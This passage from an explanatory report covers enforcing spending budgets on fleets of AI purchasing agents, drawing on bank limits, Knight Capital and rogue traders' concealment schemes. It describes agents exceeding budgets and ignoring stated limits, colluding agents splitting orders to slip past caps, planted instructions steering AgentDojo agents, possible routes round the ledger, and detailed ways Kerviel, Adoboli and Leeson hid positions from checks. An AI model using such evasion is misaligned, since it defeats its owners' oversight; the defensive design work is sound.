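Liu and colleagues compared the counter with no message. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) added a placebo, an unrelated sentence about as long as the one announcing the budget. A small open model tried to repair 136 faulty programs, four times each, under a token cap that allowed about two attempts.

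| Condition | Repairs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% |
| Cap, no message | 53.5% |
| Cap and unrelated sentence | 60.7% |
| Cap and stated budget | 57.9% |

Stating the budget appeared to help by about four percentage points, but the placebo, an unrelated sentence, helped by seven. A countdown after every turn did no better than a meaningless log message. The enforced cap, by contrast, cut the tokens used per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179. However, an agent with only two attempts has little to plan, so a stated budget might matter more in longer tasks.

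Larger models also handle budgets badly. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer and deducted units from their budgets for every action, such as 18 for a keyword search and 260 for a research tool. On questions that a search using few units could answer, Claude Sonnet exceeded its budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake and never used the research tool on 115 questions that required it. In a separate test, the researchers raised GPT-5.4's budget enough to cover an option that had previously exceeded it, but the model's use of that option rose only from 0% to 3%.

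Agents are also poor at forecasting what they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models at each step of a task how much more budget they would need to finish. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated in all four kinds of task. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as more than 70% likely after using 60% of the budget.

Training can help agents stay within budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that struggled to finish tasks within budget even though they saw the remaining amount at every turn. After training that penalised overspending, they stayed within budget much more often, including with budgets they had not seen in training. A flat penalty for any overspending generally produced the best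 compliance. This is the closest match to a trader's fine, but because the penalty doesn't grow with the overspend, an agent that is already over budget loses nothing more by going further. Any penalty for recorded overspending also gives an agent a reason to avoid having its spending recorded.

These tests cover only a few models, and newer ones may do better. For now, an owner should assume that an agent will not slow down by itself. The software that approves orders can instead imitate the dealers by requiring more value from each order as headroom shrinks. With invented thresholds, for example, it might accept any order expected to save at least 5 cents per dollar of charge while less than half the allowance is in use, then require 10 cents above half and 20 cents above three-quarters.

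### Fixed allowances or quick changes

Banks change limits slowly partly because managers have little time and traders need to believe the limits will hold. Neither reason applies to software that manages agents, which could revise every allowance each minute. But revising allowances that often would be nearly the same as having a single shared pool, where any agent can draw on whatever the others have left. Separate allowances stop one group from draining the pool. That protection is lost if headroom goes to whichever group asks for it.

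Suppose the company gives two groups $125,000 each, and a faulty price feed makes steel look almost free to one of them. With fixed allowances, that group can put at most $125,000 at risk. But the faulty price also leads it to request more headroom. If the other group is using 25% of its allowance and the software hands over the rest on request, the first group can put $218,750 at risk. A rule that no allowance may grow by more than 10% a day would limit the first group to $137,500 on the first day and give someone time to check the price.

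Under the slow rule, allowances can rise too late to be of much use, as bank limits did in March 2020. For the purchasing company, though, a late increase usually just delays an order, which is less serious than the large loss a mistaken increase can cause. It makes sense for the company to review allowances monthly, expect to leave most unchanged, and keep a small reserve that a person can release for urgent orders. It can cut allowances immediately as long as it takes only real headroom.

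Fixed allowances can also encourage hoarding. If a group loses whatever it leaves unused, it has a reason to exaggerate its needs or to reserve money for orders it may never place. *A conflict resolution strategy for capital allocation?*, also from Risk.net, describes similar incentives at banks, where desks argue for whichever allocation method makes their own returns look best. It also mentions traders who knew of trades that would have lowered the bank's overall risk but had no incentive to make them, because most of the benefit would have gone to other desks. Agents whose developers reward them only for their own group's results might behave the same way.

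The forecasts that Lin and colleagues collected point to the opposite problem, groups that ask for too little and keep coming back for more. The ledger can correct both errors, because it holds the group's actual spending. If a group has used C dollars on k of its T planned orders, a simple forecast of what it still needs is

(C ÷ k) × T − C

A group that has used $30,000 on six of ten orders should need about $20,000 more. Lin and colleagues found that, in a simulated warehouse, this kind of forecast often did about as well as the models' own estimates of future spending. Reservations should also expire, so an agent cannot hold budget indefinitely for an order it never places.

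Moving allowances towards groups with good records, as banks do with desks, is riskier for agents. Bank desks earn most of their income from commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices, so higher earnings often mean that more customers want to trade. An agent's good record may only mean that it has not yet had a rare disaster. Suppose one group has a 1% chance of a serious failure each week and another has a 0.1% chance. The riskier group has an 89% chance of going twelve weeks without a failure, and the safer group has a 99% chance. If the owner could not tell the groups apart at first, twelve weeks without a failure from one of them would lower the chance that it is the riskier one only from 50% to 47%.

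Earnings per dollar of VaR would be an even worse guide, because it would favour the bets that Armstrong and Brigo describe, which nearly always make money but on very rare occasions ruin the bank. A better reason to raise a group's allowance is that it has had to turn down valuable orders, provided that software outside the group estimates their value.

### One reallocation in numbers

Suppose the company has divided its $250,000 among three groups. The steel group wants to place an order with a charge of $30,000 but has only $10,000 of headroom. The machinery group has six refundable orders outstanding at $1,000 each, so it appears to be using 6% of its allowance.

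| | Machinery | Steel | Packaging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| In use now | $6,000 | $90,000 | $15,000 | $111,000 |
| In use if charges on existing orders rise | $84,000 | $95,000 | $22,000 | $201,000 |
| New orders expected | $0 | $30,000 | $8,000 | $38,000 |
| Spare (or short) | $16,000 | ($25,000) | $20,000 | $11,000 |
| **New allowance** | **$90,000** | **$125,000** | **$35,000** | **$250,000** |

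The steel group needs $25,000 more, because the charges on its existing orders could also rise. Taking it all from machinery would leave that group with $75,000. If nobody confirmed the six machines before the refund period ended, their charges would rise to $84,000, putting the group $9,000 over its allowance without placing another order. If the other two groups had also used their full allowances by then, the fleet would have $259,000 at risk. Taking $10,000 from machinery and $15,000 from packaging leaves every group enough for the worse case.

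Before approving the move, someone should check the steel price against a source that the agents do not use, and see whether other groups have also suddenly asked for more. The ledger should then change all three allowances in one indivisible step. *Concordat* (2026), software for running language-model agents, similarly deducts from an agent's allowance whatever it hands to another agent. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a transfer could increase the giver's allowance.

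The $25,000 should go back when the steel arrives and someone accepts it. If it went back on a fixed date while the order was still outstanding, the steel group could exceed its allowance just because a delivery was late.

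## Checking and charging each action before it happens

An allowance limits an agent only if something blocks its next action when the headroom runs out. Stockbrokers faced this problem when computers began sending orders faster than people could review them, and US rules now require brokers to check every order before it leaves the firm. A fleet of agents needs the same check, and a way to stop two agents from using the same headroom at once.

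### What brokers must check

By 2010, some US brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the brokers' names, bypassing the brokers' systems. A broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not learn of them until after the orders had traded. In November of that year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ended the practice by adopting Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule.

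The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why checking after a trade is too late. Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The text of the rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to have controls designed to block an order if:

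- it would take the customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- its price or size is outside reasonable bounds, either alone or together with other orders over a short period;
- it appears to duplicate another order; or
- the person placing it may not trade that security.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial checks, so it cannot rely on a customer's promise to stay within a limit. It must also review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

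Most of this carries over to the fifty purchasing agents. The broker's overall limit corresponds to the company's $250,000 total. Exclusive control means no agent should be able to change its own limit or the software that applies it.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US trading in listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, a year after the rule began to apply to it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

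Knight used an automated router to break each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, its staff installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

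When trading opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server turned Power Peg back on. With no working counter, the server kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold short.

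Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account where these trades collected, but nobody had connected that limit to the router. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million could have stopped the router almost at once.

Instead, Knight relied on people to watch a screen that showed positions after trades had happened. The screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Some trading groups had their own position limits, but these did not include orders that Knight had sent but were not yet filled.

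Several of Knight's systems screened customers' orders for errors, but they did so before the orders reached the router, so they missed the faulty orders that the router created. A fleet should therefore check each action at the point where a tool carries it out, because an agent may not follow the plan it submitted. Agent software can also repeat the mistake of having a limit that blocks nothing. In an early version of *Concordat*, agents could keep running after using up their dollar budget.

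Knight's staff had little chance of fixing the problem in time. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While the router was still trading, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which turned on Power Peg there too and increased the losses. An automatic block would have stopped the router while they looked for the cause.

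Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. It later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### From request to confirmation

A fleet's equivalent of the broker's check is a ledger that sets money aside before each action. This design comes from Mohammadi, who wrote the irreversibility budget study with Laurent Bindschaedler. It resembles Chen's interface but checks every level from the agent up to the company. Suppose one of the company's agents is about to sign a machine contract with a $14,000 charge.

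1. Software outside the agent identifies the action from the tool, the address that the request goes to and the contents of the request.
2. The same software sets the charge at $14,000.
3. The ledger compares the charge with the headroom of the agent, its group and the whole company.
4. If the charge fits at all three levels, the ledger reserves $14,000 at each of them. If it fails at any level, the ledger reserves nothing and refuses the request.
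5. The tool signs the contract, which it will do only for a request with a valid reservation.
6. When the supplier confirms the contract, the ledger moves the $14,000 from reserved to spent. If the supplier turns it down, the ledger releases the money.

At each level, the test in step 3 is

spent + reserved + charge ≤ limit

The table shows invented balances for this request.

| | Limit | Spent | Reserved | Headroom before | Headroom after |
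|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $50,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $16,000 |
| Machinery group | $100,000 | $65,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Company | $250,000 | $180,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $16,000 |

If another machinery agent now asks to sign the same kind of contract, the ledger rejects the request because the group has only $6,000 left, even though the company has enough headroom and the agent might too.

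Step 6 is harder when it is unclear whether the action took place. Suppose the agent's connection drops just after it sends the contract. The supplier may have received it, so releasing the reservation would let another agent spend money that the company may already owe. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, sensibly has the ledger release a reservation only when it is certain that the action never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement is available, the ledger charges the full amount.

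The ledger also has to handle ordinary faults. It should count a confirmation once even if it arrives twice, which it can do if every reservation has its own number. After a crash, it must recover the reservations that were open. If reservations expire, the tool must refuse expired ones, or a slow agent could act after the ledger had given the reserved amount to another agent. Repairing the ledger after a failure does not reverse payments that have already gone out.

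### Two agents and the same $40,000

Steps 3 and 4 must happen as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two agents can both pass the check before either one's spending appears in the ledger. For example, if the company has $40,000 left, agents A and B could each get approval for an order with a charge of $30,000.

| | Check only | Check and reserve together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sees $40,000 left | A reserves $30,000, leaving $10,000 |
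| 2 | B sees $40,000 left | B asks for $30,000 and the ledger refuses |
| 3 | A spends $30,000 | A spends $30,000 |
| 4 | B spends $30,000 | B waits or places a smaller order |
| **Result** | **$20,000 over budget** | **$10,000 left** |

Programmers call this a race condition. It is easy to miss in testing because the code works when agents act one at a time. Agents that use language models are especially prone to it, since a call to a model can take several seconds and leave a long gap between checking the balance and recording the charge.

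Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, produced this race with real model calls. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each made a call that used 23. With no lock on the budget, all three saw enough left for their own call, and together they used 69 units in all 30 trials. When each agent had to lock the budget and reserve its units first, the total never exceeded 60. Khan had set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, so the 30 trials are closer to one demonstration than to 30 separate pieces of evidence.

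The same experiment shows that reservations can stop agents unnecessarily. Each call used 23 units, but the software did not know this in advance and reserved 31. Two reservations came to 62, just over the budget of 60, so only one agent could go ahead, although the budget would have covered two calls. Splitting the budget into three fixed shares of 20 was worse, because no agent could reserve 31 and all three had to stop. With a budget of 100, the shares were large enough and all three finished. In Khan's wider tests, the default method reserved four to six times the amount actually used, and a method that learned from past calls reserved about twice as much as was used. The ledger returns the excess after each call, but other agents may have had to wait in the meantime.

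Khan also collected 110 reports about agent budgets from 21 open-source projects, including 63 confirmed cases of overspending on model calls. Eleven of the 110 concerned problems that arise when an agent hands work to several others, as in the experiment. Because Khan searched for reports of overspending, the sample cannot show how common overspending is, but it shows that independent teams keep making the same mistakes.

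### Ledgers on several machines

A lock like the one in Khan's experiment protects a budget only inside one program on one computer. If the company runs its agents on five machines and each keeps its own copy of the balance, the same race condition can occur. If every copy shows $40,000 when the network fails, each machine could approve $40,000 of orders, for a total of $200,000, or $160,000 more than the company has left. The copies can disagree for as long as the network is down, whereas two agents on one machine can conflict only within a few seconds.

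There are three ways to run a ledger across machines:

| Arrangement | Normal running | If a machine loses its connection |
|---|---|---|
| One central ledger approves every charge | Each action waits for a reply | The machine's agents must stop |
| Each machine gets part of the budget in advance | Fast, but some money sits idle | Agents can spend that part and no more |
| Machines spend freely and compare records later | Fast, with nothing idle | The fleet can overspend |

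Mohammadi argues that enforcing a budget requires coordination before the money is spent. Comparing records later lets the owner detect an overspend but not prevent it.

The purchasing company could reasonably start with one central ledger, because an order can usually wait a second for approval. If the connection fails, agents can still read prices and write drafts, which aren't charged to the budget. For orders that cannot wait, each machine could hold a small advance of, say, $10,000. The ledger has to treat that $10,000 as unavailable to everyone else until the machine reconnects and reports what it spent. If the ledger reclaimed the money while the machine was disconnected, that machine and another could both spend it.

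The bookkeeping takes very little time. In Mohammadi's test, checking and reserving at three levels and then confirming typically took 2.6 millionths of a second, and one ledger handled hundreds of thousands of reservations a second. But the test ran on one computer and kept everything in memory. A real ledger would be slower because it must save each entry to disk and often exchange messages with other machines.

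### A simulated rush to buy

Mohammadi simulated a fleet with the purchasing company's figures. Each run lasted 1,000 time steps. In a normal step, each agent had a 0.05% chance of proposing an order. A price alert raised that chance to 5% for 50 steps. On average, the fleet proposed about 24 orders in the 950 normal steps and 125 in the 50-step rush.

A typical order was worth about $15,000. The company recovered 75% of an order's value on average and lost the other 25%. The loss varied from order to order, so the ledger charged 52% of an order's value, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases.

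The table shows the average loss with and without the shared ledger, as a multiple of the $250,000 tolerance.

| Agents | Individual caps only | Shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

With individual caps, losses grew roughly in line with the number of agents, because each new agent added its own cap. With the ledger, none of the 300 runs overspent, which puts the chance of an overspend below about 1.3% under the simulation's assumptions. The ledger charged each order 52% of its value and was full at $250,000 of charges. Orders lost only 25% of their value on average, so average losses stayed near 0.48 of the tolerance (25 ÷ 52), or about $120,000. The rest of the tolerance was there to cover unusually bad orders.

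### Circuit breakers and split orders

A circuit breaker is a simpler control that stops all the agents once their recorded losses reach a threshold. In the simulation, with a breaker set at the full tolerance and receiving loss data instantly, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance, because the breaker reacted only after the order that crossed the threshold. When the data arrived 50 steps late, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than the 2.4 times with no breaker, because the rush lasted only 50 steps and was over before the breaker could respond.

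Few companies would get results as good as the instant version's, since a bad purchase may not show up as a loss for weeks. A breaker is still worth having behind a ledger because it responds to actual losses rather than charges, so it can catch a problem that the ledger charged the wrong amount for.

Attackers can get past a cap on each order by splitting a large order into smaller ones. In the simulation, colluding agents moved $1.5 million past a $50,000 cap by splitting it into at least 30 orders, which took the fleet's losses to 3.9 times the tolerance. The ledger let through only $459,000. Splitting the transfer more finely didn't help the agents, because thirty orders of $50,000 carry the same total charge as one order of $1.5 million.

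This protection depends on charging every order in proportion to its value. If orders below some size were free, as small coupons are in Chen's system, agents could avoid the charge by splitting a transfer into small orders. A $459,000 theft is also still large, and charging it at 52% of its value uses almost the whole $250,000 budget, leaving nearly nothing for honest agents.

An attacker can get more transfers through by waiting for the budget to refill. When agents spread their orders over three budget periods, 72% of the planned transfers went through. Mohammadi also tried a longer-term limit of 1.5 times the tolerance, but it either stopped ordinary work or made no difference.

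### Wrong prices

The ledger guarantees that charges stay within the budget, but losses can still exceed it if the charges are too low. Mohammadi therefore tested the ledger with charges that were wrong in several ways.

| What was wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| Charges at half the correct level | Overspent in 32% of runs |
| Charges at four times the correct level | Only 5% of proposed orders, by value, went ahead |
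| Colluding agents' final transfers labelled refundable | $1.0 million moved; overspent in 77% of runs |
| Recovery fell from 75% to 25% during the rush | Overspent in 59% of runs |
| The same fall, with charges corrected 5 steps later | Overspent in 39% of runs |
| The same fall, with charges corrected 10 steps later | No better than no correction |

Charges that are too high cause complaints, so someone soon investigates. If charges are too low, nobody notices until losses occur, because the ledger shows the fleet within its budget. Mohammadi reasonably concludes that an owner who is unsure should err on the side of charging too much.

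The fall in recovery is the most worrying case, because the event that makes agents buy may also make their purchases hard to resell. If every agent buys steel on the same false alarm, the company has to sell a lot of steel at once. A full ledger holds about $481,000 of orders, since 52% of that is $250,000. If the company loses 75% of the orders' value instead of 25%, it loses about $361,000. Correcting the charges helps only very early in the rush, because most of the budget is used up within a few steps.

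Accurate charges also let agents do more. When some orders were refundable and others final, a ledger that charged each kind separately let through 1.8 times as much business as a cap on total face value, and was just as safe. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the two kinds of order became more alike.

### Blocked orders

With a budget equal to the $250,000 tolerance, the ledger approved every ordinary order before the rush but only 14% of the orders during it. With a budget of $125,000, it still approved 93% of ordinary orders, so a tighter budget mostly blocks orders during the rush.

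Doubling the budget to $500,000 led to overspending in 33% of runs. Halving the charges gave almost the same result because either change lets the agents place twice as many orders. The owner cannot use the average loss to justify a larger budget. With $500,000 of charges, the average loss would be about $240,000, just within the tolerance, but many runs lose more than the average.

Whether 14% is too low depends on whether the rush was a mistake. If the price alert was correct, the ledger stopped the company from buying before prices rose, and a person would need to approve extra spending quickly. If the alert was false, blocking the orders saved the company money. The simulation does not settle this, because it measures the losses from orders but not the profits.

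### Recorded agent runs

The simulation assumes that many agents respond the same way to one event. To see whether real agents do, Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests, τ-bench and AgentDojo. About 22% of the agents' tool calls had an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, a deletion or a message.

In τ-bench, several agents attempt the same task separately. Across 165 tasks, they chose the same kinds of outside action far more often than chance would predict. This is weak evidence of a shared trigger, because every competent agent should issue a refund when a customer asks for one and is entitled to it. We can infer little from this about purchasing agents with different jobs.

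The AgentDojo runs are closer to the problem, because agents with different tasks all read the same planted malicious instruction. Across 35 such instructions, the same outside action appeared in 84% of runs on average, and in 48% for the instruction with the least agreement. A single planted message can therefore lead much of a fleet to take the same action at once, even when the agents have different jobs. The tests deliberately gave every agent the same message, so they don't measure how often that would happen in a company.

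### What constructed prices leave out

The ledger's perfect record against fifty agents is less impressive than it looks, because Mohammadi chose the distribution of losses and then calculated the 52% charge from it, which guaranteed that the charge was right. Given the right charge, the record follows largely from the ledger's rule of refusing to go over $250,000. A real company would have to estimate the charge from its own records, and the tests with wrong charges show how much depends on that estimate.

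The simulated agents also proposed orders at random and did not react to a refusal, although Chen's live tests showed that real models do. An agent might also look for a tool the ledger does not cover, such as a company credit card stored in a browser. No simulation of the ledger can rule that out, so the owner has to make sure every route to a supplier passes through the same check.

The simulation never returned money to the budget when an order turned out well, so it may have blocked more orders than a real fleet would and made the ledger look worse than it is. Mohammadi did not test a full version on real tools. The results are good evidence that individual caps fail when many agents act at once, but they do not show how well a company could set its charges.

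### Limits in an agent's instructions

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented at a July 2026 workshop, describes a system for agents that bet on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A language model estimates the probabilities, and ordinary code controls the money. The code limits the size of each bet, the total at stake and the amount at stake on any one event. It also closes positions that have lost too much and stops new bets when the whole account has fallen too far. The paper rejects the much easier approach of writing the limits into each agent's instructions and trusting the agent to follow them.

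The researchers replayed the agent's past forecasts under different betting rules. Betting $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7% of the money staked. With the code's checks, the agent made 42 bets instead of 58 and lost 4.7%. But with so few bets, the margins of error overlap heavily, so the checks may have made no real difference. The agent made a profit, of 15.9%, only when the code also chose the size of each bet. No version included the limits in the model's instructions, so the replay does not compare instructions with code.

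For that comparison, Wang and colleagues rely on an earlier experiment and report that its agents "frequently ignored" the risk guidance in their instructions. In that experiment, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each received $10,000 to trade on a real prediction market for 57 days. Their instructions included advice on managing risk, and code stopped any model from putting more than 15% of its account into one market. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. But the study does not count how often the models ignored the advice, and poor forecasts, mostly about the weather, explain much of the loss.

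In one episode of the experiment, a model lost 9% of its account in a little over five hours when several related bets went wrong together. The 15% cap in the code applied to each market separately, so it did not limit the combined loss.

Nabi and colleagues provide better evidence on instructions. They tested a stated limit and an enforced one separately, using agents that repaired faulty programs. Without a stated budget, the agents used an average of 10,088 tokens per run. When the instructions gave a budget of 1,532 tokens but nothing enforced it, they used 9,281, about six times the limit. When software enforced the same budget, they used about 600. The test may exaggerate how far agents exceed a stated budget, since a small model cannot easily count its own tokens and the instructions did not tell it to stop at the limit. A stronger model that could see the price of each order might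 do much better.

Agents can overspend a shared budget even if each one follows its instructions perfectly. Agents A and B might both be told never to spend more than the company has left. If both check the balance before either spends, each could see $40,000 and spend $30,000, putting the company $20,000 over budget.

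## How rogue traders hid their breaches

Knight Capital's position limit failed because nobody had connected it to the software that was trading. At several banks, the limit system ran as designed and still showed a trader within bounds, because the trader had entered false trades or kept real ones out of the reports. (The breaches at JPMorgan in 2012 and Credit Suisse in 2021 were different, since managers knew of them and allowed them.)

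Most rogue traders combined several methods, but each method got past a different check, so it helps to take them separately.

### False trades that cancelled out real ones

Jérôme Kerviel traded for the French bank Société Générale on a desk that was meant to take very little market risk. The bank's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) explains that such traders buy one set of investments and sell a very similar set, hoping to profit from small differences in price. The amounts on each side can be large even when the risk is small. The bank therefore capped the desk's net position at €125 million.

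Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors, describes how Kerviel got round that cap. He traded futures on share indices, which are contracts that gain or lose value as the overall stock market moves. He then entered false trades in the opposite direction in the bank's system, which netted them against the real ones. By 18 January 2008 the real position had reached €49 billion. The table illustrates the netting with an invented round figure for the false trades.

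| Entry in the bank's system | Amount | Did it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Index futures bought on exchanges | +€49.0 billion | Yes |
| Offsetting sales | −€48.9 billion | No |

The two lines net to €100 million, which is within the limit, but the real position was 392 times the limit. If share prices had fallen by 1%, the bank would have lost about €490 million while its risk reports showed a loss of about €1 million.

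Kerviel's manager checked the desk's net position against the limit but did not use the database that listed every trade. The inspectors believe that checking it would have exposed the fraud. The bank also had no control to detect very large gross positions.

Kerviel's scheme began in July 2005 with a position of about €10 million in one company's shares, and his hidden positions stayed below about €140 million through 2006. In January 2007 his manager resigned, and nobody took over the job for two and a half months. Kerviel approved the March earnings of his own main trading book. By the end of that month he had bet €5.5 billion on a fall in share prices, mostly German ones, and in July the bet passed €30 billion. He closed it, built another of about the same size in the autumn, and ended the year with no open index positions and a hidden profit of €1.5 billion. In the first 18 days of January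 2008 he bet €49 billion on a rise. The bank found the position on 20 January and lost €6.4 billion selling it over the next three days, which left a net loss of €4.9 billion on the whole scheme.

Kerviel had to hide his profit as well as his risk, because his authorised work could not have earned €1.5 billion. He hid the profit with pairs of false trades. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. The two trades left no net position but created a false loss of €22.7 million, which cancelled out real gains. The inspectors counted 115 trades of this type, and 947 that hid risk and unrealised gains.

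The deposits that Société Générale paid on its futures would have revealed Kerviel's real position. A clearing house, which stands between the two sides of each exchange trade, requires a deposit for every futures contract, and false entries in a bank's own system do not reduce it. The bank's brokerage subsidiary, FIMAT, sent it a daily statement of the deposit due on each account, and one account held only trades from Kerviel's main book. From April 2007, that book accounted for about a quarter of the net deposits that the equity derivatives division owed through FIMAT's Frankfurt office, and for up to 60% in early November.

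The team that supplied the deposits worked from the total and did not know whose account it was. A monthly breakdown of the cost went only to a manager who was five levels above Kerviel and too senior to study it line by line. Five times in the first 18 days of 2008, another team topped up the deposits with more than €500 million in cash, compared with once in all of 2007. Nobody had told that team to watch for unusual amounts.

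Kweku Adoboli used a similar method at the Swiss bank UBS. His London desk dealt in exchange-traded funds and index futures, and its net limit in 2011 was $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. According to the *Final Notice* (2012), a penalty decision by the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's bank regulator, the losses came mainly from real index futures, which Adoboli hid behind false trades that appeared profitable.

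UBS's software made it easy to hide risk with false trades. A trader could record a futures trade with another part of the bank under the general name "internal", without saying which part. The software did not create a matching entry on the other side, so a single false entry could reduce the desk's recorded net risk without adding to anyone else's.

UBS compared the two sides of its trades, a check that can reveal when one side is missing. One of Adoboli's trades appeared on a daily list of mismatches from mid-July 2011 until he reversed it in August. A junior employee accepted his explanation and did not report the mismatch to anyone more senior.

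The FSA dates the first concealment to December 2008, when the amounts were much smaller. UBS discovered the trading nearly three years later, on 14 September 2011, and lost $2.3 billion. A jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. He received a seven-year prison sentence.

### An account missing from the reports

Nick Leeson hid his losses from his head office without needing false offsets. He ran both trading and settlement at the Singapore futures subsidiary of Barings, a British bank, and put his unauthorised trades in an account numbered 88888. The Herald reported that he hid this account from the London office, sent the office false reports and misstated his profits. London's totals could therefore be wrong even if it added up the reports correctly.

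The scheme lasted more than two years, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson* (1995) put the losses at S$373.9 million (Singapore dollars) at the end of 1994 and S$2.2 billion, or about US$1.5 billion, when Barings collapsed two months later. The Herald reported a loss of £827 million.

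As at Société Générale, the exchange's margin calls (demands for more money to cover losses) reflected the real positions, in this case Nick Leeson's at Barings. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, a Risk.net article, describes the findings of two inspectors for the government of Singapore. They found that another Barings company, Baring Securities, received daily details of the margin calls on all the bank's Singapore trades.

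Barings also paid those demands. The Independent reported from the Singapore inquiry that the group sent S$1.7 billion to cover Leeson's losses, and that it should have investigated his requests for money thoroughly from June 1994. Barings' controls failed to separate customers' trades from the bank's own, which The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* described as a key criticism in the Bank of England's report. This may be one reason Barings did not investigate thoroughly, because customers owe their own losses, so a large payment to an exchange need not mean that the bank has lost money.

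Leeson also interfered with records in Singapore. He netted one client's position against another's, gave false information to the exchange's accounting system, and told staff to shred one copy of the records of account 88888 and hand him the other, according to documents that The Independent described.

The Singapore exchange noticed a $100 million shortfall in the account's margin. The Independent reported that one of the exchange's senior officials wrote to Barings on 11 January 1995, saying that Leeson's absence did not excuse the lack of an adequate explanation. Nobody else at the subsidiary seemed to know about the account.

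Managers in London were meanwhile discussing a separate $75 million discrepancy. One explanation was that Barings had been caught in the middle of a deal between two other firms and had paid one of them by mistake. On 13 February the head of group risk control told a management committee that the discrepancy was an "operational error".

Administrators took over Barings on 26 February. At the end of January its losses had been only a quarter of their final size, and the Singapore inspectors thought that until February the group could probably have saved itself. The Dutch group ING later bought it for £1. Britain's Board of Banking Supervision published its official inquiry, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), that July. In a debate on the report (Hansard, 1995), Lord Eatwell listed "a total management failure at Barings" among the causes, alongside Leeson's concealed trading.

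### Entries changed before anyone checked them

A bank normally discovers a false trade when it asks the other party to confirm it. Kerviel avoided this by choosing trades that the bank would not check for days or weeks, then cancelling them before the check and entering new ones.

| False entry | When the bank would check it | What Kerviel did |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with a delayed start | A few days before it took effect | Cancelled it before then |
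| Trade with a subsidiary, ClickOptions | Once a month | Cancelled it before or during the check |
| Trade with the other side marked "pending" | When the trading and back-office systems disagreed | Cancelled it by the time staff asked |
| Correction to the value of his trades | At the end of the month | Removed it before then |

The corrections were meant to let trading assistants fix errors in the bank's pricing models, and they rarely exceeded €1 million. Traders were not supposed to enter corrections, but the software allowed it. One correction, entered in Kerviel's book on 10 January 2008, subtracted €1.49 billion.

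Société Générale had no control that examined the history of cancelled and changed trades, and the bank's inspectors concluded that one would probably have uncovered the fraud. They also found that almost 15% of the false trades had come from Kerviel's trading assistant, who reported to the operations division rather than to the traders and was supposed to be the first check on them. The inspectors saw signs of collusion but could not question the assistant because of the criminal case, and they left the matter to the courts, where only Kerviel later stood trial.

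The scheme ended because a copy of some of Kerviel's false trades remained after he cancelled them. At the end of 2007 he had eight false contracts on the books with ClickOptions, a subsidiary of the bank. In early January he replaced ClickOptions with the name of an outside broker. The bank's systems counted the risk that an outside firm would fail to pay, but not the risk that a subsidiary would. On 7 January they showed an exposure to the broker so large that staff suspected a mistake. Kerviel cancelled the contracts two days later, the warning disappeared and the risk team closed the case.

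But on 8 January the back office had sent a file that still contained the contracts to the accounting division, which used it to work out how much capital the bank needed. On 15 January the results showed the exposure again. The accountants did not understand Kerviel's explanations and kept asking. When he learned that the problem was the lack of a collateral agreement with the broker, he said the contracts were really with a different bank and forwarded a forged email as proof. A manager suggested calling that bank on Saturday 19 January, and the call revealed that the trades did not exist.

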